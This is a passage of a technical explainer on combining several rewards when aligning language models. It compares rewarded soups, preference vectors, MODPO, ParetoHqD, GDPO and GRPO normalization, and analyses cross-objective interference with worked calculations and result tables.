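As a simplified case of how the averaging could work, suppose each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters, at a rate η_i. The best policy for a sum of the rewards with weights μ_i is then an average of the separate policies, in proportion to μ_i · η_i. If the safety reward falls four times as fast as the helpfulness reward, equal reward weights give a mix of 20% helpful policy and 80% safe policy. A user's weights on the rewards are therefore not always the right weights on the parameters, and Rame and colleagues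 suggest checking the parameter weights on separate examples.

In the Rewarded Soups paper's own tests on summaries with LLaMA-7B, the averaged policies did about as well as MORLHF. The area between each front and an ideal point, where lower is better, was 0.367 for rewarded soups and 0.340 for MORLHF on news, and 1.176 for rewarded soups and 1.186 for MORLHF on Reddit posts. In the assistant tests by Yang and colleagues, MORLHF was consistently better.

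Rame and colleagues also found that averaging compared best with MORLHF when the rewards were similar, and they expect it to do worse when rewards are fully opposed. Training on opposed rewards moves the policies further apart, which makes the assumption less likely to hold. Averaging is therefore least reliable when rewards conflict strongly, and those are the cases where users most need a choice.

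A newer method makes the separate runs cheaper. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two DPO models per preference, one on the normal labels and one with the labels reversed. Subtracting the parameters of the second from those of the first gives a "preference vector", and the final model is

θ = θ_base + η_help · φ_help + η_harm · φ_harm

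where θ_base is the starting model, each φ is a preference vector, and each η sets its strength. On eight H100 GPUs, the four DPO models for Llama-3.1-8B took 4 hours in total, compared with 31 hours for rewarded soups.

Human judges ranked the resulting answers alongside those from three other methods. Liang and colleagues report win rates of 77.5% for helpfulness and 52.2% for harmlessness, compared with 38.4% and 58.6% for rewarded soups. Their model also refused fewer harmless questions (10.1% against 18.9%). But when they built the vectors from PPO-trained models, the refusal rate rose to 69.8%, so the earlier advantage probably owed a lot to DPO, not just to how they combined the models.

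Adding a preference requires only two more DPO runs, but it can reduce performance on the others. On a smaller model, adding vectors for honesty and psychological support reduced the helpfulness score from 1.39 to 1.01 and the harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67. Both stayed well above the starting model's scores.

### A cheaper run for every choice of weights

MODPO keeps MORLHF's separate run for each choice of weights but replaces reinforcement learning with a version of DPO. Take a pair in which people found answer A more helpful than B, and let m be the policy's margin for A, as defined earlier for DPO. If d_s is A's safety reward minus B's, the loss is

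−log σ( (m − w_s · d_s) / w_h )

where w_h and w_s are the weights on helpfulness and safety. If d_h is the helpfulness difference that matches how often people choose A, the average loss is lowest at

m = w_h · d_h + w_s · d_s

This is the difference in the weighted reward that MORLHF would maximize, so in theory both methods produce the same policy. MODPO needs preference pairs for at least one objective and accurate reward models for the others.

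Zhou and colleagues report that each model for the safety task took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF. For long-form question answering, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0. But MODPO needs as many runs as MORLHF, so 1,001 models at 4 GPU-hours each would take about 4,000 GPU-hours.

ParetoHqD, Gu and colleagues' method that represents a preference as a direction, also trains one model per choice of weights. It uses only 100 examples in the first stage and 50 in the second. The first-stage examples come from answers that no other answer in the dataset dominates. If there are too few, Gu and colleagues add the answers that are undominated among the rest, and repeat until they have enough.

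This selection compares answers to different prompts, so a pasta recipe that scores well on both helpfulness and harmlessness can eliminate every answer about cleaning products. The selected data may contain many prompts on which the objectives don't conflict and few that teach the model to handle a conflict.

### Comparing cost and quality

Gu and colleagues compared six methods on the assistant task, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the rewards. MOD, one of the six, trains one policy per reward and combines the policies' predictions for each token as it writes an answer. The collapse rate in the table is the share of answers that repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. A higher hypervolume is better.

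| Method | Choices of weights | GPU-hours | Collapse rate | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 5 | 2,272.84 | 35.39% | 0.3777 |
| Rewarded soups | 11 | 923.68 | 31.29% | 0.3605 |
| MOD | 11 | 923.68 | 49.71% | 0.3545 |
| MODPO | 5 | 514.19 | 13.99% | 0.5074 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 132.47 | 41.88% | 0.6325 |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 55.87 | 7.03% | 0.7526 |

The different numbers of weights affect both running time and quality. With eleven choices of weights, MORLHF would take about 5,000 hours and MODPO more than 1,000, making MODPO slower than rewarded soups rather than faster. More policies also fill in more of the front. On a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with (0, 0) as the reference point, five evenly spaced policies have a hypervolume of 0.375 and eleven have 0.45. This effect is too small to explain why ParetoHqD's hypervolume is twice MORLHF's.

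MORLHF's low score is surprising because it is the only method in the table that directly optimises the weighted reward for each choice of weights. Poorly tuned reinforcement learning or a weak starting model could explain it, so the table doesn't show that MORLHF is inherently worse.

ParetoHqD's small, carefully chosen training set seems to matter much more for preventing collapsed answers than how the method represents preferences. Gu and colleagues blame the collapse on weighted sums, which they say lead models to learn conflicting patterns. But when they kept ParetoHqD's first stage and chose its 100 examples with a weighted sum, the collapse rate was 6.74%, compared with 6.11% when they used directions. Supervised training on the full dataset produced a rate of 35.74%, almost the same as MORLHF's.

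The time ParetoHqD takes also depends on how many choices of weights it covers, though only slightly at this scale. Generating new answers took 83.5% of the time, and Gu and colleagues say this part doesn't grow with the number of choices. Fine-tuning took about 0.84 hours per choice, which would come to roughly 840 hours for 1,001 choices. They acknowledge that keeping a separate model for each choice becomes unmanageable.

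Rewards-in-Context had the second-highest hypervolume even though more than 40% of its answers had collapsed. Hypervolume is calculated from reward-model scores, and the reward models evidently gave high average scores to a set of answers that included a lot of broken text. Yang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both scored test answers with the reward models they had used to label or select training data, and a method that learns a reward model's mistakes will look better on such a test. Zhou and colleagues also used the same reward models for training and evaluation in their question-answering experiments, but in one safety test they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge the answers. Human judges, like those in the study by Liang and colleagues, are a better check on whether a method that needs less computation still gives people what they want.

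### Who sets the weights

Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users of Rewards-in-Context could request harmful scores through the prompt. A provider therefore has to restrict which harmlessness scores users can request, and each restriction rules out some trade-offs that the model could otherwise offer.

Rame and colleagues argue that letting users choose the trade-offs is more transparent than leaving the choice to engineers and a small group of annotators. They also worry that personalised models could reinforce people's biases and polarise public debate, and they endorse "personalization within bounds". They suggest that models trained on carefully inspected rewards could set those bounds, but someone would still have to choose the rewards.

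Bounds matter most when an answer affects people other than the user. The teacher can reasonably decide how long or funny an explanation should be. But if the teacher gives safety a low weight and leaves the resulting recipe where a student can find it, the student bears part of the risk without having chosen the weights.

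## GRPO with two rewards: how different results get the same training signal

The weights developers choose for several rewards matter only if they affect the updates. GRPO normalizes the rewards before each update, which can give quite different results the same advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes this problem and proposes normalizing each reward separately.

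### Two answers and two yes-or-no rewards

With several rewards, developers usually add up each answer's rewards before GRPO compares it with the others in its group. The advantage is then

A = ( answer's total − average total in the group ) / standard deviation of the totals

Suppose a model gives two answers to a maths problem, with one yes-or-no reward for being correct and another for being short. Each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Dividing each total's difference from the average by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap between the answers and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. An answer that earns both rewards therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that earns only one.

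Liu and colleagues call their alternative GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. It normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

A = (r₁ − mean of r₁) / (standard deviation of r₁) + (r₂ − mean of r₂) / (standard deviation of r₂)

A second normalization, over the whole batch, stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Runs without this step occasionally failed to converge. The table leaves this step out and compares GDPO with both GRPO and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

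| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GDPO distinguishes 0 and 2 from 0 and 1. It still treats 1 and 2 like 0 and 1, which seems reasonable because the answers differ on one objective in both cases. But the last two columns differ only by a constant factor, so dropping the division works just as well in this example.

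The methods differ once there are more answers. Here are four answers to one problem:

| Answer | Correct | Short | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.37 |

Both versions of GRPO give the first three answers the same advantage because each has a total reward of 1. GDPO gives the correct one a higher advantage than the other two. Only one of the four answers is correct, while two are short, so correctness has the smaller standard deviation and gets more weight when each reward is divided by its own.

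Liu and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. As the number of answers or rewards grows, GDPO produces far more than GRPO, while dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds only a few. They take this as a sign that GDPO gives a more precise training signal. However, if developers want to maximise the sum of the two rewards, the first three answers are equally good and should have equal advantages. GDPO in effect divides each reward by its standard deviation on that prompt, so the rewards' weights vary between prompts and change as the policy improves. Experiments are needed to show whether this trains better models.

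GDPO doesn't always recover the distinctions that GRPO loses. In one of the paper's examples, two of three answers earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, although Liu and colleagues write that it would, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added.

### A format that the model never learned

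The first experiment trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools. One reward, either 0 or 1, checked whether the output had the required format. The other ran from −3 to 3 and measured how well the tool calls matched the correct ones. Training lasted 100 steps with four answers per prompt, and Liu and colleagues averaged five runs of each method. These are the results for the smaller model:

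| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

On the larger model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the model ended up worse at the format than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the reward ranges suggest a more specific cause. Within a group, the correctness reward can differ by 6 points and the format reward by only 1. When four answers are equally correct, ordinary GRPO scales up their differences in format, so the advantages are as large as those from differences in correctness. Without the division, those advantages stay small, and groups that differ in correctness dominate the updates.

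The same imbalance complicates the comparison between GRPO and GDPO. GDPO gives both rewards the same spread, so some of its lead over GRPO may come from fixing the scales, as with any weighted sum, rather than from making finer distinctions.

### Correct answers within 4,000 tokens

The mathematics experiment is a cleaner test because both rewards were 0 or 1. A response received one reward if its final answer was correct and the other if it was at most 4,000 tokens long. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps on competition problems, generating 16 answers per problem.

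With both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. An update on combined rewards raises each reward only to the extent that it varies together with the combined reward, and at this stage shortening responses was evidently the easier way to raise the combined reward. Correctness then recovered, more strongly under GDPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness started to fall and its longest responses grew sharply, while GDPO kept improving on both.

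The hardest test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems on which the models could write up to 32,000 tokens. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses over 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

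GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model but never beat the untrained model's accuracy. For the smallest model, GDPO's better normalization mostly avoided the damage GRPO did. It is useful to nearly match the original accuracy with far shorter responses, though Qwen3-4B-Instruct still lost almost 7 percentage points of accuracy.

Results on easier tests are more mixed. The smallest model's accuracy on AMC, another competition, rose from 62.0% to 64.5% with GRPO and to 69.0% with GDPO. For the two larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate on several tests. The claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO therefore holds better for length than for accuracy.

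### Why lower weights changed so little

Liu and colleagues tried to prioritize correctness over brevity in the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length, but this only slightly increased the share of AIME responses over the limit. When they cut the weight from 1 to 0.5, the share rose from 2.1% to 2.3% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% with GDPO. At 0.25, it was still below 5%.

They explain that the model maximises the length reward first because writing a short response is much easier than solving a competition problem. The length reward therefore needs a very small weight to offset the difference in difficulty.

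A simple calculation points to another cause. Leave normalization aside, and suppose a model solves a problem with probability p_short if it keeps to the limit and p_long if it doesn't. With weight w on length, its expected totals are

short response: p_short + w

long response: p_long

A long response has a higher expected total reward than a short one only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. With w = 1, that can't happen. With w = 0.5, the extra length has to add more than 50 percentage points, which probably happens on few problems. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 10% of the time with a short response and 30% of the time with a long one. Even with w = 0.25, the short response has the higher expected total, 0.35 against 0.30, although it is usually wrong. This follows from the definition of the weighted sum, which rewards brevity whether or not the answer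 is correct.

GDPO can make the pressure towards brevity even stronger. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and all 16 are short except one of the correct ones. GRPO gives this long, correct answer the same advantage as a short, wrong one, −0.85. GDPO gives the long answer −2.78 and a short, wrong answer only −0.72, because a violation that occurs once in 16 answers is far from the average in standard deviations. Halving the weight on length changes these to −0.91 and −0.84, so the long, correct answer still does worse. This fits GDPO's very low rates of over-long responses. Separate normalization can therefore work against the objective that developers care about most.

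### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues then changed the reward itself. Under the conditional version, a response earns the length reward only if it is within the limit and also correct. In the calculation above, the expected totals become

short response: (1 + w) · p_short

long response: p_long

For the hard problem with w = 1, the totals are 0.20 for the short response and 0.30 for the long one, so the long response is now better. If the model solved the problem 80% of the time with a short response and 90% with a long one, the totals would be 1.6 and 0.9, and the short response would be better. A long response therefore earns more only where the extra length helps a lot.

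The table shows AIME accuracy and the share of responses over the limit for the 7-billion-parameter model, which started at 55.4% and 85.6%.

| Weight on length | GRPO, ordinary reward | GDPO, ordinary reward | GRPO, conditional reward | GDPO, conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
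| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Using GDPO with the conditional reward and equal weights, the model reached 57.7% accuracy, with 12.3% of responses over the limit. Its accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. The averages over all five mathematics tests are firmer evidence. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 70.4%, while the share of over-long responses fell from 54.2% to 4.9%.

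At equal weights, switching to the conditional reward raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points under GDPO, and switching from GRPO to GDPO raised it by 4.4 points under the conditional reward. The definition of the reward therefore mattered about as much as the normalization method. The weights also had a clearer effect with the conditional reward, at least under GRPO, where each cut to the length reward's weight let more responses run long. Under GDPO, almost all of the change came with the first cut.

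As with Llama 2's safety threshold, developers have to decide which objective comes first. They also need a reliable way to check whether it has been met, which is easier for maths answers than for safety or helpfulness. The condition also removes the incentive to keep wrong answers short, so a model may write long answers to problems it can't solve.

In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code, first with two rewards, one for passing tests and one for brevity when all tests passed. GDPO had a higher pass rate than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates differed by at most 0.7 points. GDPO still produced fewer errors and fewer over-long responses than GRPO, but its pass rate was lower on every benchmark than with two rewards,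 by 3.3 points on one. Because GDPO gives each reward equal spread, adding a reward reduces every existing reward's share of the training signal.

### Rare and noisy rewards

Normalizing amplifies rewards that hardly vary, as with the safety scores for cooking questions, and GDPO normalizes each reward within every group. If one answer in 16 earns a yes-or-no reward, its normalized score is +3.75 and the others get −0.25. If half of them earn it, the scores are about +0.97 and −0.97. The large score for a rare success helps if the success is real, since the policy has few other chances to learn from it. If the grader made a mistake, the same large score reinforces a bad answer.

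*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for GRPO with a single reward, the minimum noise in the update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward on that prompt. A yes-or-no reward has a variance of 0.25 if answers earn it half the time and about 0.01 if they earn it 1% of the time, so the minimum is about 25 times higher for the rarer reward, everything else being equal. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, so one rarely earned reward can add noise to the whole sum.

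*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a formula for graders that make mistakes. With a yes-or-no reward, the average gap between the normalized advantages of good and bad answers is

(1 − false negative rate − false positive rate) / standard deviation of the reward

Suppose a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, and the grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is about 3.1, compared with 4.6 for a perfect grader, so training still favours right answers on average. But half of the answers the grader accepts are wrong, because wrong answers are 19 times as common as right ones. If the grader is no better than chance, the average gap is zero, but under GDPO its scores would still add as much variation to the training signal as a useful reward does, and all of that variation would be random.

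This problem doesn't arise when every answer in a group gets the same reward, because every answer is then exactly average. To protect against rewards that barely vary, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) add a small constant to each standard deviation in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*. The constant only helps if the standard deviation is also tiny. When one of 16 yes-or-no scores differs from the rest, the standard deviation is 0.25, so a small constant makes almost no difference.

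### Results from other groups

Several other groups have had some success with separate normalization. Chen and colleagues used it to train models to answer questions about images, and report that accuracy was 2% higher on average than with GRPO. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (*BalCapRL*, 2026) trained models at Apple to write image captions, with rewards for accuracy, coverage and language that can take any value between 0 and 1. They prove that the problem of equal totals under GRPO also applies to such rewards, and report better captions with separate normalization. They also counted the language reward only if the caption's length was within a set range relative to a reference caption.

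*LightningRL* (2026) rewarded language models for accuracy and speed, and found that normalizing the two rewards separately substantially reduced the share of answer pairs with nearly equal advantages. This confirms that the method makes more distinctions between answers, but it is little evidence of whether those distinctions are the right ones.

The most informative comparison comes from Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCalib*. They gave models facts remembered from earlier conversations, each of which the model should ignore, use a little or base its answer on. Nine rewards covered every combination of how the model should have used a fact and how it did use it. A perfect response scored 100, and each step of overuse or underuse halved the score. Averaged over three runs, the results were:

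| Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 72.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.3 | 79.4 |

GDPO was clearly better on one model. On the other two, the differences are close to the variation between runs.

Separate normalization doesn't guarantee stable training. *Two is better than one* combined agreement between answers with the model's own certainty, and the policy still degenerated around step 240 when the researchers relied on separate normalization alone. They had to add a penalty on the small share of tokens most responsible for the loss of diversity.

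In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) tried four versions of his own method for normalizing rewards separately on a search agent, with up to five rewards for things like correct answers, use of sources and low cost. None beat a single combined reward in which good behaviour counted only if the answer was correct. Two of the four runs crashed or ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against GDPO itself. Verma partly blames dilution of the correctness signal, which is plausible because the sum of five unrelated rewards with equal spread and equal weight has a correlation of only 0.45 with any one of them.

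Cao and colleagues point out that GRPO and GDPO both give every token in a response the same advantage, even if one sentence overuses a remembered fact and another ignores something important. Their own method still normalizes each reward separately, but directs it towards the tokens that the relevant facts influenced. This method scored highest on all three models and was the only one that reduced both overuse and underuse on all of them. Every other method they trained, including GDPO, reduced one kind of error but increased the other on at least one model.

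## Nine ways of combining rewards compared: one objective falls while the total rises

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) study trade-offs like those Cao and colleagues saw, where training on combined rewards improves some objectives but makes another worse. They call this cross-objective interference. They worked out when a single update causes it, then tested nine existing ways of combining rewards. They found interference in nearly every run on two small models, but in hardly any on a third.

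### When an update helps or hurts an objective

Let s(y) be the combined score of an answer y, for instance a weighted sum of its rewards, and let p(y) be the probability that the policy currently gives that answer. A step towards higher scores, with a KL penalty that holds the policy near its current state, leads to the new probabilities

p_new(y) = p(y) · e^(η · s(y)) / Z

where η sets the size of the step and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same solution as before, with η in place of 1/β. When η is small, e^(η · s(y)) is close to 1 + η · s(y), and Z is close to 1 + η · s̄, where s̄ is the policy's average score. Dividing one by the other gives

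p_new(y) ≈ p(y) · [ 1 + η · ( s(y) − s̄ ) ]

so answers that score above average become more probable. To see what happens to one objective, multiply both sides by its reward r(y) and add up over all answers:

new average of r ≈ old average of r + η · [ average of (r · s) − (average of r) · (average of s) ]

The square bracket is the covariance of r and s. The objective rises when this covariance is positive, meaning that answers with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on this objective, and falls when it is negative. The combined score's covariance with itself is its variance, which is positive unless every answer has the same combined score, so any small enough step raises the combined score.

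Suppose a policy gives one of two answers to a maths problem. One is correct but long and disorganised, and the other is wrong but short and clear. With equally weighted yes-or-no rewards for accuracy, clarity and brevity, the correct answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3. The policy initially gives the wrong answer with probability p = 0.2, and each step adds 0.5 to that answer's log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p).

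| Steps | Probability of the wrong answer | Average accuracy | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The covariance is −p(1 − p)/3, where p is the probability of the wrong answer. It is most negative when the two answers are equally likely. It returns towards zero as p approaches 1, so a covariance near zero can mean that the policy already gives the wrong answer almost every time.

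For a weighted sum of two rewards, the covariance of the first reward with the total is

w₁ · Var(r₁) + w₂ · Cov(r₁, r₂)

An objective's own variance always pushes it up, so it falls only if a negative covariance with the other objective outweighs that variance. How easily this happens depends on the policy. In the example about cleaning products, while the policy still rambles 70% of the time, any weight on helpfulness between 0.04 and 0.96 raises both helpfulness and safety. Once the policy has stopped rambling and gives the other three answers equally often, only weights between 0.493 and 0.507 raise both. Weights that work well early in training can therefore hurt one objective later, even though the rewards haven't changed.

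### Thirty runs on MATH-500

Lu and Jiang used six datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, though not in every combination. Five of the nine methods combine rewards: a weighted sum with equal weights, weights that change during training, a Lagrange multiplier like the one in Safe RLHF, a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarization, and PAMA, a recent method for language models. The other four work on the gradients: MGDA, which comes from the general study of multi-objective optimization, and GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, which come from research on training one network for several tasks.

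The main comparison used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and kept a fifth of them for testing. Each response could earn three yes-or-no rewards:

- **Accuracy:** the final answer matches the reference.
- **Clarity:** the response marks its final answer and shows its steps, for example with a numbered list or words like "first" and "then".
- **Conciseness:** the response is shorter than the average of all responses generated so far in that run.

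A program computes all three, so flaws in a learned reward model can't explain the results.

Lu and Jiang define interference as a fall in one objective from its peak, with at least one other objective improving after that peak. The fall must exceed both 15% of the range the objective covered during training and the usual fluctuation between evaluations. They chose 15% because runs trained only on accuracy lost at most 11% of their range, while comparable runs trained on all three rewards lost between 23% and 45%.

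They trained three models with each of the nine methods and with their own method, COVER. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of them on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. On the third model, Qwen3-1.7B, only the equal-weight sum caused interference. These runs used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO without clipping. The pattern was much the same with GRPO.

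The Qwen2.5 base model started at 2% accuracy, so it ended far above where it began even after falling from its peak. The instruction-tuned version started at 48%, peaked at 53–58% under every method except PAMA, and then ended at 38–46%, so training made it less accurate even though accuracy was one of the rewards.

Accuracy also fell on two of the three larger models, each tested with one method. It dropped from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 51% on Ministral-8B, but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's responses shortened from about 1,900 tokens to about 650, while the other two models' responses fell to roughly 100. On Qwen3-1.7B, responses in the one run that showed interference shrank to about 210 tokens. Accuracy probably falls when responses become too short to hold the reasoning.

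### Three objectives or unstable training

Accuracy might have fallen because reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward. To check, Lu and Jiang trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on each reward separately, with three runs per reward.

| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
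| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Early in training, accuracy was similar with one reward (0.51) and with three (0.47), so most of the later gap comes from adding the other rewards. Some drop from the peak would appear anyway, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements on only 100 problems. This affects runs with one reward as well as runs with three.

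Training on all three rewards raised their total as intended. The final averages add up to 2.32 out of 3, compared with 2.03 for the control run on accuracy alone. The equal weights are therefore part of the problem. As in the GRPO experiments with a length limit, a short wrong answer can earn more than a long correct one.

The definition of conciseness adds to the pressure. In those GRPO experiments the limit stayed at 4,000 tokens, so a model that met it earned nothing more by writing less. Here the limit is the average length of earlier responses, which falls as responses get shorter, so the model has to keep shortening them to keep earning the reward.

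Shortening also explains much of the damage on other datasets. On MBPP, a set of small programming tasks, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. On XSum, a summarization dataset, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054. The faithfulness score rose because it measures how much of the summary also appears in the reference, and a summary that short can easily score high.

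The study is less informative about helpfulness and harmlessness. It included PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, but measured harmlessness with a classifier for toxic language, and the model already scored 0.999 before training. It measured helpfulness by word count, capped at 120. Lu and Jiang found no interference on this dataset, but the two rewards could hardly have conflicted.

### What the covariance law leaves unexplained

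If the law explains interference, an objective that declines should have a negative covariance with the total. Lu and Jiang recorded the covariance for each training prompt. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts. Helpfulness, again a capped word count, ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction-following gained 0.19. This fits the law only loosely, because the fall is hardly larger than the variation between runs and the average covariance was very slightly positive.

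The larger declines don't fit the covariance explanation. On MATH-500, the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. On XSum, the covariance for coverage was negative on 1.9% of prompts, yet coverage fell by more than three quarters. The pass rate on MBPP also fell, although its average covariance was positive.

Lu and Jiang's explanation is that the law is local and describes only one update. That seems incomplete, because a long decline consists of many updates, and accuracy should rise at every small step where the covariance is positive. Some other assumption must fail. The derivation treats the probability of each answer as separately adjustable, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to be brief on easy problems can also shorten its answers to hard ones. The steps may also be too large for the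 approximation to hold. Finally, the covariance is measured on training problems and the accuracy on test problems.

To explain why only some models are affected, Lu and Jiang prove a second result about the whole course of training. It gives conditions under which the gradient is small only near the best achievable total, so training can't stall at a poor policy. The policy must already give the best answer with high probability, that answer must have a high combined score, and the updates from its individual tokens must reinforce one another. If these conditions fail, training could stall at a policy that does well only on the easy objectives.

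The theorem is hard to apply to Lu and Jiang's own experiments. It assumes exactly one best answer, but on MATH-500 every response that is correct, clear and short earns the same maximum reward. Any particular response of a hundred tokens also tends to have a tiny probability. Lu and Jiang describe the theorem as mainly an explanatory framework because some of its terms require too much computation, so they have no measurements showing that Qwen3 meets the conditions better than Qwen2.5.

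### COVER: raising the weight of a neglected objective

COVER, short for covariance-floor enforced reweighting, uses the covariance to adjust the weights during training. For each objective, it tracks a moving average c̄ of the covariance between the objective's reward and the strength with which the update reinforces each answer. If c̄ is below a target c*, the weight w rises by the rule

log w_new = log w + α · (c* − c̄)

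where α sets the speed. Otherwise the weight stays the same. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, it never comes down again.

The table shows averages over three runs on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model for different accuracy targets. A target of 0 gives the ordinary equal-weight sum.

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
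| 0 | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and a target within that range did no better than equal weights. With higher targets, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, much like a schedule that keeps shifting weight towards accuracy. Lu and Jiang don't report how this compares on MATH-500 with fixing the weight on accuracy at, say, 60% from the start, which a developer would want to know. On IFEval, they did test weights fixed at COVER's own averages, which gave lower instruction-following than COVER (0.676 against 0.714) but higher helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729).

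COVER's most favourable results come from single runs. On the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, it lost only 0.04 of its peak accuracy in one run, but the average loss was 0.10 with the best target in the table. In a single run on Qwen3-1.7B, it lost 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the equal-weight sum, and reached the highest final accuracy of any method, 0.65.

The benefits were smaller in other tests. On MBPP, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but conciseness ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864. On XSum, COVER failed because coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, before the weight had risen much. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a target of 0.10 reliably helped. A target of 0.40, which had worked best for the small model, produced the largest drop over the first 210 steps. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective at the expense of conciseness and doesn't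 improve all objectives at once.

### Looking for an update that helps every objective

Another approach changes the direction of each update. Even when two gradients conflict, some direction between them may help both objectives.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the shortest vector that a weighted average of the gradients can produce. With gradients g₁ to g_m, it chooses weights α_i, none of them negative and adding up to 1, to minimise

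‖ α₁ · g₁ + … + α_m · g_m ‖²

If the shortest vector isn't zero, a small step along it improves every objective.

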